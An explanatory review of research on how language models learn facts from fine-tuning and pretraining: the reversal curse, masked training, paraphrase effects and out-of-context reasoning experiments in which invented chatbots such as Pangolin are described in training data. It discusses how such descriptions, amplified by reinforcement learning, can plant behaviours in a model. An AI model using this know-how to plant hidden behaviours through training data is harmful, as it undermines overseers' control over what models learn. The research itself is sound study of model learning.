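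Masked training teaches a model the reverse prediction from the original sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested it on BERT-Large, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides, and on Gemma-3 4B, which predicts text from left to right. For Gemma-3, they put each sentence into the training text twice, first with blanks and then in full. If the blanks hide Daphne Barrington's name in the first copy, the model has to predict it in the second copy after seeing her film in the first. On celebrity facts that the models had seen in only one order, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of reverse queries and Gemma-3 answered 45.0%, compared with almost none after ordinary training. These scores are a poor way to compare the two methods, since the models differ in size, design and pretraining. Other celebrity facts appeared in both orders, which may have helped both models.

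BERT-Large did this with a fixed masking rate of 15%, although Kitouni and colleagues' results suggest that such a rate should fail. At that rate, a four-token name is fully masked only about once in 2,000 times. A model that already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining may need few such examples, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which part of masked training matters by repeating the experiments without ever hiding the earlier item, which they call the source. The models were still shown both items together and trained to fill in other words, but reverse accuracy fell to 0% on the celebrity dataset and the two others they tried.

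They also trained a masked model on forward sentences in which the first item and the relation were sometimes hidden, but the second item never was. The model saw the second item in every example and needed it to predict the first. When they asked for the second item in the same sentences, accuracy was 0%. This is a forward query, so word order can't explain the failure. The result shows that a model can use a word as a clue throughout training and still be unable to produce it.

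Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that assistant fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answer, not on the question. If researchers plant Pangolin that way, with questions that contain the name and answers that don't, the name is never a prediction target, even as an opening word.

### One stored fact or two?

If masked training makes both directions work, the model might have stored one fact that it can read either way, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue for two. They recorded the models' internal states as they answered forward and reverse queries, and found that the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart on average across 20 facts. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. It couldn't distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact in Gemma-3, and in BERT-Large it mostly confused reversals with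 steps to other facts about the same source.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The model is about to answer Alice in one state and Bob in the other, so the states might differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. The classifier could detect only linear relations, and Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a more complicated mapping between the two directions could exist. The 0% scores for sources that were never hidden are better evidence, because a model that could retrieve one stored fact in both directions should have scored above zero on them.

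Jeon and colleagues seem at first to disagree, because they attribute the success of masked diffusion models to shared storage. These models learn by filling in text with a random share of its tokens masked, and they generate text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps. Jeon and colleagues noticed a gap in the usual explanation for why this training helps. Training on "\_\_\_\_'s husband is Bob" teaches a model to predict Alice to the left of Bob, but a reverse query such as "Bob's wife is \_\_\_\_" requires it to predict Alice to the right of him. The objective alone doesn't explain why learning the first should help with the second.

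In their analysis of a one-layer model, the clue "Bob" adds $\alpha\,Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$ to the score of "Alice". The stored weight $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$ is the same wherever the two words appear, and only $\alpha$, the blank's attention to "Bob", depends on their positions. Training on one word order therefore strengthens a link that the model can use in the other. In experiments with pairs that always appeared in the same order, one-layer diffusion models correctly answered 34% to 56% of reverse queries, depending on the length of the text, while a one-layer next-token model answered none. Reverse accuracy was considerably lower when the position encoding made the stored link depend on where the words appeared. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, forward-only fine-tuning steadily raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, though that probability stayed below the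 forward one.

The two accounts are compatible. In Jeon and colleagues' theory, the two word orders share the link from Bob to Alice. The link from Alice to Bob is a different weight, $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$, and training has to strengthen it separately. Masked training stores both links because it sometimes hides Alice and sometimes Bob, whereas next-token training on "Alice's husband is Bob" only trains the model to predict Bob.

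### Is the limit inherent to next-token models?

Ma and colleagues, including Zhu, present the most direct challenge to that claim. They kept the next-token objective and added no reversed facts, yet their 1-billion-parameter model answered about half of the reverse queries. Their method, the Identity Bridge, adds seemingly uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

They prove that this can work in a one-layer model, using the known tendency of gradient descent to end up with simple weight matrices. A stripped-down example with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for the prompts Alice and Bob, and the rows for the answers Alice and Bob. The forward fact requires a 1 in the lower left, the two identity sentences require a 1 in the upper left and lower right, and x is the untrained link from Bob to Alice:

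$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ma and colleagues measure a matrix's simplicity by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and treat a smaller norm as simpler. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so the simplest solution includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, both diagonal entries can be 0. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the simplest solution omits the reverse link. The example ignores the words "husband" and "wife", which determine whether Bob should lead to Alice or to himself. For the proof, Ma and colleagues assume that the vectors for the two relations are exact opposites, which idealises what pretraining teaches.

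The simple version failed when Ma and colleagues tried it on a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. A combination of three kinds of sentence worked: "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and "The name of Bob is Bob". From these, the model can learn that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" go by the same name, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. It then has to infer that Bob's wife is also Alice. Ma and colleagues show that, in their one-layer setting, this is equivalent to a form of out-of-context reasoning, like inferring that Mike speaks Japanese because he lives in Japan and others who live there speak it.

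A next-token model can answer reverse queries without having seen the facts in reverse order, so the limit is not inherent in that sense. But forward statements alone still don't teach the reverse. Ma and colleagues prove this for their one-layer model, and Llama's reverse accuracy stayed at about zero without the extra sentences. The limit comes from the training objective and the data together, and changing either can remove it.

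The recipe is also consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the source has to be a prediction target. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice a target right after a phrase that refers to Bob, so it arguably states the reversed fact without naming him. "The name of Alice is Alice" also makes Alice a target, but it failed, so being a target is not enough by itself.

The Identity Bridge is fragile as a practical remedy. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names like "Catalina". The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. The method also relies on a relation that pairs each person with one other and has a familiar inverse. "Answers in German" has no such inverse, and Pangolin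 may share the habit with other chatbots, so it is unclear what the corresponding sentences for a planted character would be.

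## How many paraphrases does a model need before it can use a new fact?

There is no fixed number. Training on three to ten wordings of a fact often improves a model's answers to questions about it, though how much depends on the data. Acting on a fact seems to take more wordings. GPT-3 couldn't act on descriptions of Pangolin and other invented chatbots after seeing each description in only one wording, but sometimes could after seeing about 30. Putting the same information in a different order can help more than choosing different words, and only reordering trains a model directly for reverse queries.

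### One description, 300 copies

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one unusual task, and described each in a single sentence. Their first experiment used training data with 300 copies of each description. After fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model on this data, they asked it 100 questions addressed to each chatbot by name and counted how often it performed that chatbot's task. It succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards, a difference they attributed to noise in the automatic grading of one of the tasks. The model scored worse after five passes through the data than after one.

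For the second experiment, they wrote five versions of each description and had ChatGPT expand them into 300. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no version showed a chatbot doing its job. The model succeeded 17% of the time. Each chatbot had as many documents as before, so the improvement came from the variety rather than from more repetition.

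Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations. The training data described three further chatbots and included 50 examples of each one doing its job, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. Demonstrations without paraphrases left the score no higher than before fine-tuning, but adding 300 paraphrases raised it to 37%. The researchers then varied how many of the repeated descriptions they replaced with paraphrases, keeping the demonstrations and dataset size fixed. Replacing 10%, or about 30 documents per chatbot, was enough to raise the score clearly above its level before fine-tuning.

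These averages hide large differences between the chatbots. With 300 paraphrases and the demonstrations, the largest and smallest GPT-3 models scored as follows:

| Chatbot | Job | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's dialling code | 60% | 0% |
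| Narwhal | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's task is the easiest because its description contains the exact sentence that the model has to produce. A perfect score on Quokka alone would bring the average across the seven chatbots to 14%, so the 17% without demonstrations may come largely from Quokka. Pangolin, the most famous of the seven, failed completely under this prompt.

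The wording of both the training data and the test mattered. The same large model's average score ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompt formats. The model did best in the format used in the demonstrations, which let it write out a thought before replying.

Accuracy increased with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 14%, 29% and then 37% for the largest. Berglund and colleagues found the same trend on a second set of ten jobs. They also report an improvement with size for Llama-1, but averaging its scores over the seven chatbots gives about 22% for the model with 7 billion weights and only 23% for the one with 13 billion. Larger GPT-3 models also did these jobs better when the instruction was in the prompt, so some of their improvement has nothing to do with learning from descriptions. Accuracy was consistently lower when the model had to rely on what it had learned in fine-tuning.

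### Recalling a description, acting on it and combining it with another

Models recalled descriptions much more easily than they acted on them. Berglund and colleagues tested recall by checking answers to 50 new prompts for the right keywords. All sizes of GPT-3 eventually scored close to the maximum, although the larger ones needed fewer examples. A small model could therefore report that Raccoon gives antonyms without ever giving one when answering as Raccoon.

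Another experiment suggests that a model can sometimes recall a fact without training on paraphrases of it. In the training data, two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description without a source, which matched one of the two outlets. The researchers then asked the largest GPT-3 model what the remaining 20 chatbots do. When the unsourced descriptions had matched TechNews for 75%, 90% or 100% of the 40, the model gave the TechNews version for 92% to 100% of the 20. When they had matched each outlet equally often, it did so for 60%. So the model had stored descriptions that it saw in only one wording per outlet, and could choose between them. But it had seen unsourced descriptions of other chatbots in training, so this test was closer to completing a familiar kind of text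 than to answering a question in new words.

Combining two facts was harder than acting on one. To test this, Berglund and colleagues added 200 documents per chatbot that linked its name to an alias, such as its maker, without mentioning its job. They then addressed the chatbot only by the alias. To reply correctly as Latent AI's assistant, the model had to recall that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin replies in German. Llama-1 with 13 billion weights had the best average accuracy, at 9%.

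Nearly all the success was on the German task. With one prompt that mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, GPT-3 models still answered most of Pangolin's questions in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, and no other explanation is obvious. Oddly, the largest model never answered in German in the easier test, where the prompt named Pangolin. The two results come from different prompts, which again shows how much these scores depend on the prompt used.

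A low score for acting on a description doesn't mean that the description has no effect. In their last experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 with 7 billion weights on the paraphrased descriptions, with or without those of Pangolin. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The prompts asked Pangolin, in English, for film reviews. The reward for a reply y was

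$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

where sentiment(y) lies between 0 and 1 and German(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Replying in German just one time in ten therefore adds 1 to the average reward, as much as perfectly positive sentiment could.

The model that had never read about Pangolin learned to write positive reviews but never learned to earn the reward for replying in German. The model that had read about Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its final reward was almost ten times as high. In the earlier test, a Llama model of this size had answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time, so occasional German replies were evidently enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. This matters for planted characters because assistants usually go through reinforcement learning, which could turn a description's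 barely measurable effect into a dominant one.

### What varied text changes inside the model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer the most detailed explanation of why variety helps. They generated short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences that gave, in order, the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The full name appeared only at the start, and later sentences used a pronoun. They trained a small model from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model how to answer questions, but the facts about the second half came only from the biographies.

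With one biography per person, the model learned the texts almost perfectly but could barely answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning data. More variety made a dramatic difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
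| Five, with different wording and order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger model until it had seen each person's single biography 1,350 times, but the extra repetition didn't help. Shuffling the facts once for each person didn't help either, because the model still saw each person's facts in only one order.

The reason is that a fixed order lets the model learn the wrong association. In the original biographies, the employer always comes fifth. What the model learns to estimate is therefore

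$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

but a question about the employer supplies only the name and requires

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

The first probability doesn't have to depend on the name. There were 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. Fewer than one person in a hundred would share both with somebody else, so the date and city identify a person nearly as well as a name does. The model can learn that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton works at Meta without linking Meta to Anya Briar Forger. The birth date comes straight after the name, so the model has no earlier facts to predict it from, and it was the one fact that the model got right fairly often, at 33%.

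Shuffling the sentences removes the shortcut because the name becomes the only clue that always comes before the employer. If the employer comes first, no other facts precede it, and if it comes third, the two facts before it differ from one version to the next. Rewording the sentences without reordering them is less effective because the same facts still come before the employer each time.

To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the facts in the model's internal state. They froze the trained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had been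 trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. In a second test, the model read only the person's name. The classifier's accuracy in this test closely tracked the model's accuracy at answering questions after fine-tuning.

The order of facts in the paraphrases therefore matters as well as the number of paraphrases. A hundred wordings that always mention Latent AI before German could still lead a model to associate German with Latent AI and not with Pangolin. Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar when they shuffled the facts in the biographies but kept them in fixed pairs, for instance with the birth date always before the birth city. The model was much better at predicting the second fact of a pair once it had read the first.

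Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They left the original group's biographies unchanged and fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. On more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The classifier results suggest that the model learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then did so for everyone. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the varied text probably has to resemble the biographies it is meant to help with.

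Questions can also replace paraphrases if the model sees them early enough. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions, then gradually began to store the other people's biographies in the same usable form.

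Masked training, which helps with reverse queries, did not solve this problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 15% of the words hidden, it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on most other facts, even with varied biographies. The model can predict a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" after it without learning whose birthplace it was. Like a fixed sentence order, the "WA" is a clue that won't be there when someone asks the question.

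It is less certain how far these results apply to fine-tuning a large pretrained model. These models were small and trained only on biographies, so they had to learn what a question is as well as the answers. A pretrained model has already been trained on varied text about millions of real people, which might have the same effect as the celebrity biographies. But if that were enough, GPT-3 should have been able to use the 300 identical descriptions of Pangolin. Perhaps one-sentence descriptions of chatbots are too unlike ordinary biographies for the habit of attaching facts to names to carry over, or perhaps attaching the fact to the name was not the main obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li's shortcut can't be the whole reason GPT-3 needed paraphrases, because a one-sentence description has no earlier facts for the model to link the new fact to.

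### Variety, repetition and the amount of text

Adding ten paraphrases to a document also makes the training data 11 times as long. A model that does better afterwards may have benefited from the new wordings, from meeting the fact more often, or from more training steps. The earlier studies of ordinary fine-tuning didn't separate these possible causes.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 billion weights on Wikipedia text about events that happened after the models' training data ended. They then asked 910 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so these scores measure recognition:

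| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the original text | After adding ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca-2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases tested and had not levelled off at ten. But the paper doesn't report keeping the total amount of training constant, so the gains may have come from more training rather than more variety. Even with ten paraphrases, fine-tuning was far less effective than looking up the relevant text and putting it in the prompt, which brought Mistral to 87.5% accuracy.

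Paraphrases add less when the test is close to the training text. In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) turned each test question and its answer into a statement, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller", and fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model on the statements. On one dataset, the model answered 66.3% of questions exactly right after training on a single wording, and 68.5% with ten times as much paraphrased data added. One wording worked nearly as well here because the question "Who was the Super Bowl 50 MVP?" uses the same words in the same order.

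Kang and colleagues also developed a substitute for paraphrases. They trained small extra modules to disturb the model's internal state roughly as rewording a sentence does, then switched these on during fine-tuning. This raised the score to 72.5% with a single wording of each fact. So the benefit of paraphrases doesn't depend on the particular sentences, or even on adding more training text.

Another experiment supports the same point with a cruder method. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, replaced a random share of the tokens in the training text each time the model read it, but still trained the model to predict the original next token. For example, the model might see "like the irrigation Scientific" instead of "as the Chief Scientific" and still have to predict "Officer". They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on documents about 24 invented companies and had another model grade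 its answers. Mistral-7B scored 13.6% after ordinary training on the original documents, 22.4% after ordinary training on nine times as much reworded text, and 26.8% after training on the original documents with random tokens replaced.

The comparison with paraphrases is rough, because Pulivarthi and colleagues also report 27.4% for ten times as much reworded text, and one extra rewording seems unlikely to add five points. Still, noise that carries no information did about as well as several paraphrases. They explain that a model trained on identical text in every pass learns accidental patterns in it. With ordinary training, the loss on test questions began to rise after about seven passes, but it stayed stable with the noise. Combining noise and paraphrases worked best, so paraphrases do more than prevent this kind of overfitting.

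*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) found that the gains from adding paraphrases level off, which Ovadia and colleagues did not find. Its method breaks a document into separate facts and then rewords each one. On the same kind of data about invented companies, a Llama model's accuracy rose as the number of paraphrases per fact went from none to five, but most of the gain came from the first three. Splitting a text into single facts may already provide some of the benefit of rewording, since it puts each fact next to the name it belongs to instead of after a string of other details.

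In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the best control for the amount of text. They continued pretraining the OLMo-2 models on 36 new documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports), keeping the number of tokens about these documents the same in every version of the experiment. The tokens came from the originals alone, from the originals and nine paraphrases, or from texts in new genres, for which a language model had rewritten each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The multiple-choice scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, under conditions close to its original pretraining. Factual questions test something the document states, and inference questions require combining stated facts.

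| Text about the new documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

With the amount of text held constant, nine paraphrases were no better than repeating the originals. This seems to contradict the Pangolin experiments, where success depended on paraphrases. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases do help when the batch (the set of texts a model processes before each update of its weights) is small, and that the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. The training material was also very different. A long scientific paper states its main ideas several times in different ways, so even the original has some variety, unlike the sentence "Pangolin answers in German".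 The tests differed too, since choosing from a list is easier than acting as a chatbot.

The new genres helped even though they contained the exact answers less often than the originals or the paraphrases did. They do much more than substitute words, because they explain the same ideas to different readers and in different contexts. The benefit was small for the model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size, up to 32 billion weights. Mixing new genres with paraphrases also raised inference scores by 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points in five other models of 7 to 12 billion weights, including Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. However, a blog post or textbook chapter can supply background that the original leaves out, so the model may have received more information as well as more variety.

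Training on the new genres alone gave the best multiple-choice scores, but the model was worse at finishing a statement with the document's exact phrase than when it was trained on the originals. Text that helps a model use a fact does not necessarily help it reproduce the original wording.

These results suggest that varying the wording helps more than repeating it, but they don't support one fixed relationship between the number of paraphrases and accuracy. The newer experiments also measure only answers to questions, so they don't show how many wordings a 2026 model needs before it acts on a description. The figure of 30 from GPT-3 is a poor guide to that number.

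### Why rewording alone doesn't reverse a fact

Paraphrases that all keep the same order make the forward prediction depend less on specific wording, but they don't train the model to make the reverse prediction. That is why 100 wordings per fact didn't help with reverse queries in the celebrity experiments.

Many standard methods of rewording keep the two parts of a fact in the same order. Kang and colleagues' paraphrases all end with the answer by design. "The capital of the United States is Washington D.C." can become "In the case of the United States, the designated capital city is Washington D.C.", but Washington never comes first. Pulivarthi and colleagues add noise to the context the model predicts from, but leave every word to be predicted in its original place. Allen-Zhu and Li shuffle the facts about a person, but the person's name still comes before all of them. Some versions of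 their data repeat the full name in every sentence, but the model can predict the later mentions by copying the first.

A rewording that puts the trait first trains the reverse prediction. When a model trains on "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it has to predict "Pangolin" after seeing "German". Berglund and colleagues computed the loss on whole documents, so the model was trained to predict the name too. To address the reversal curse, they suggest augmenting the data by shuffling the order of items. Ovadia and colleagues likewise conjecture that a large and varied set of paraphrases could ease the curse, because the text would contain more of the relationships between the facts. Neither group tested its idea.

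The prediction is still fairly safe, because a reversed sentence is itself a forward fact, and models learn forward facts well. But training on reversed sentences would help only with the facts that researchers reverse, and the model would still fail to reverse any other fact that appears in only one order.

If each direction is learned separately, each presumably needs its own varied wordings. If 5% of 300 paraphrases put the trait before the name, the model sees 285 wordings that go from Pangolin to German and only 15 that go from German to Pangolin. Asking ChatGPT for "varied" sentences, as Berglund and colleagues did, leaves that share to chance. Researchers can therefore tell little from the total number of paraphrases about whether a model could name a planted character from its traits, unless they also count how many paraphrases put the traits first.

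## Does knowledge from web-scale pretraining have the same limits?

Pretraining appears to store facts in one direction, as fine-tuning does. But a web-scale corpus states many facts in both orders and in many wordings, so the limits are much harder to see in a finished model. Leading models of 2025 answered reverse queries about Wikipedia facts only somewhat less often than forward ones, whereas fine-tuned models score close to zero on reverse queries about the invented celebrities.

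That contrast has two possible explanations. Web-scale pretraining might follow a different rule, so that a model trained on "A is B" also learns to get from B to A. Or the rule might be the same, and the corpus might also contain "B is A". The difference matters in practice only for facts that the web states in one order, which the model could reverse under the first explanation but not the second. To test which is right, researchers need to know what the training text contains about a fact, and they rarely know this for web-scale corpora.

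### Models trained from scratch

A model that learns facts in one order from the start of training can't reverse them either. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in a companion paper to their study of invented biographies, all of which began with the person's name. They wrote ten kinds of question whose answer is a name. The hardest gave only a birth date, and the easiest gave all six details and required only the first name. As in the earlier study, they trained the model on questions about half of the people, so it saw many reverse queries, and tested it on the rest.

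Accuracy was near zero, even on the easiest questions. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, which had raised accuracy on forward questions to 96.6%, did not help. Neither did mixing the questions into the original training, using other network designs, or training models more than five times as large on biographies of 50 times as many people. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some details before the name, for example by giving the birth date in the first sentence and the name in the second. As they point out, asking who was born on that date is then no longer a reverse query.

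The result depended on where the name first appeared. Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help, presumably because the models could copy the later mentions from the first. An article about Sherlock Holmes names him in the first line and many times after that, so it may do little to teach a model to get from his traits to his name. Quiz questions, crossword clues and stories that reveal a character's identity late probably do more.

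Order also mattered within an answer. When the employer always came before the employer's city in the biographies, the model gave both in that order almost perfectly, but did much worse when it had to give the city first. It could also give someone's full birth date but did poorly when it had to give only the year, which came last in the date.

Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" is too strong. With the Identity Bridge, a next-token model later answered about half of its reverse queries without training on any reversed facts. But that method needed specially written sentences, and nothing suggests that the web supplies them. The more serious reservation is that these were small models trained on artificial text, and a large model trained on the web might learn differently.

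Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice* to get around not knowing what was in its training data. Almost every copy of the novel prints the sentences in the same order, so GPT-4 must have nearly always seen them in that order. Given one sentence, it produced the next 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Reciting a novel differs from knowing a fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li offer the result only as an illustration. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale and variety teach a model to reverse whatever it learns.

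GPT-4 did better with the Bible because the verses have numbers. To find the verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the text that goes with the new number. None of these steps reversed an association, because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in the training text.

### Which training texts influence a prediction

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined ordinary pretraining more directly in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of some text. It measures how far training on one text moves a particular prediction, as does the product of gradients that helps explain the reversal curse.

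They gave their models the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and looked for the training texts that most increased the probability of "George Washington". The most influential texts contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the phrase consistently before the name. In the larger models this held even though the phrasing varied a great deal, so influence carried over between wordings as long as the order stayed the same.

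Berglund and colleagues add that texts in the opposite order seem to help only by making the answer's words more likely in general. When a model had to translate English into Mandarin, training texts with the English first also had far more influence than texts with the Mandarin first.

This is the best evidence that the same rule holds in real pretraining, since the models had up to 52 billion weights and learned from natural text, but it is indirect. Influence scores depend on a series of approximations, which Berglund and colleagues find well justified, and the models were private, so outsiders can't check the results. A low score for each reversed text also doesn't rule out a small effect that adds up over thousands of texts.

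### A dispute about fine-tuning

When Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted their work on an online forum, one commenter argued that the celebrity experiment revealed a weakness of fine-tuning rather than of language models. The commenter reasoned that pretraining already gives a model evidence that "Daphne Barrington" is a made-up name or a private person, so fine-tuning must overcome that evidence as well as teach the new fact. They predicted that if the same facts were part of pretraining, order "would matter less and maybe not at all", at least for models as strong as GPT-3.

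Berglund and colleagues expected the same result from pretraining and cited the influence-function results and the trouble GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had naming celebrities when given their parents' names. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because the influence scores are estimates and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the GPT models' training data contained about the parents.

However, if the model's expectations about unknown names were the obstacle, as the commenter suggests, they should have interfered with forward queries too. Yet GPT-3 named Uriah Hawthorne and the other description-first celebrities 96.7% of the time when asked in the trained order, so fine-tuning could make it produce unfamiliar names. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no earlier expectations, and they also failed on reversed queries.

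The commenter also suggested adding a second sentence, such as one beginning "She also wrote and directed", so that the model would have to predict a word for Barrington after reading about her film. Berglund and colleagues replied that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" already contains both orders, so the reversal curse would not apply to it. Both sides were probably too optimistic. The biographies that repeated the full name in every sentence had that form, and models trained on them still could not identify a person from the details.

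### Facts added partway through pretraining

The obvious way to resolve the dispute is to add invented facts to a real model's pretraining data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, although they were studying learning and forgetting, not order. They took saved copies of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion weights, from three points in its training, and resumed pretraining on its original data with its original settings. They mixed in passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Each passage appeared ten times in identical form, ten times in different wordings, or once, with repeats 100 training steps apart.

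After each training step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some required combining several of its statements. All three kinds of prediction improved immediately after the model trained on the passage, then the improvement faded until the model trained on it again. They conclude that pretraining builds up knowledge of a fact from many small gains, each partly lost before the next.

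They describe the forgetting with a simple formula. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains at a given time after the last encounter, then between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ it changes by about

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where *a* is a constant that depends on the training conditions. Every doubling of the time since the last encounter therefore costs about the same share of the original gain.

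Repeating a passage word for word improved all three kinds of prediction more than paraphrasing it did, including predictions in reworded sentences. But the gains from exact repetition mostly faded faster, and the two methods had reached a similar level by the end of the experiment. With paraphrases, the model improved almost as much on reworded sentences as on original ones. This is a much weaker form of paraphrase dependence than GPT-3 showed with Pangolin, and it agrees better with Lee and colleagues' finding that nine paraphrases were no better than repetition under conditions close to pretraining. A phrase can also become more probable without the model giving a correct answer, let alone changing its behaviour.

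When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 texts to 128, the model gained more from each encounter but forgot faster, especially when it had to combine statements. Berglund and colleagues used batches of only 16 to fine-tune GPT-3 on the celebrities. So even if the basic rule is the same, a model may learn and forget facts at different rates in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

Chang and colleagues did not test any of the facts in reverse, so their experiment does not settle the forum dispute. Reverse tests would have required only one more kind of test sentence.

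### Celebrities and their parents

Most people care more about whether a finished model can answer the question than about the learning rule. In the forum discussion, Berglund and colleagues said that many facts appear in both directions in training data, so the curse is probably "not a big deal in practice". To find cases where it might matter, they looked for facts that people usually state in one order.

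Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name each one's mother and father. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. To allow for siblings, they asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. Even so, GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

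The 79% covers all the parents, but the 33% covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied, so on those pairs the comparison is 100% against 33%. Because the list came from GPT-4's own answers, any wrong parent left on it would count as a failure in the reverse direction.

Several other things could have lowered the reverse score:

- *Refusals.* OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. The prompt also told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't have the answer, and included an example of doing so.
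- *Ambiguous names.* A question about Tom Cruise obviously means the actor, but many people may share a parent's name. Some parents also go by several names. Berglund and colleagues later conceded that Tom Cruise was a poor example for this reason, though they thought most of the others worked.
- *Obscurity.* Most of the parents are known only because of their children, so a model has seen their names far less often.

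Refusals can't explain the whole gap. Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 models that had no post-training, and measured the probability of the correct name instead of having the models generate an answer. These models were also much better at identifying the parent than the child. Ambiguous names are harder to rule out as an explanation, since they would affect any model.

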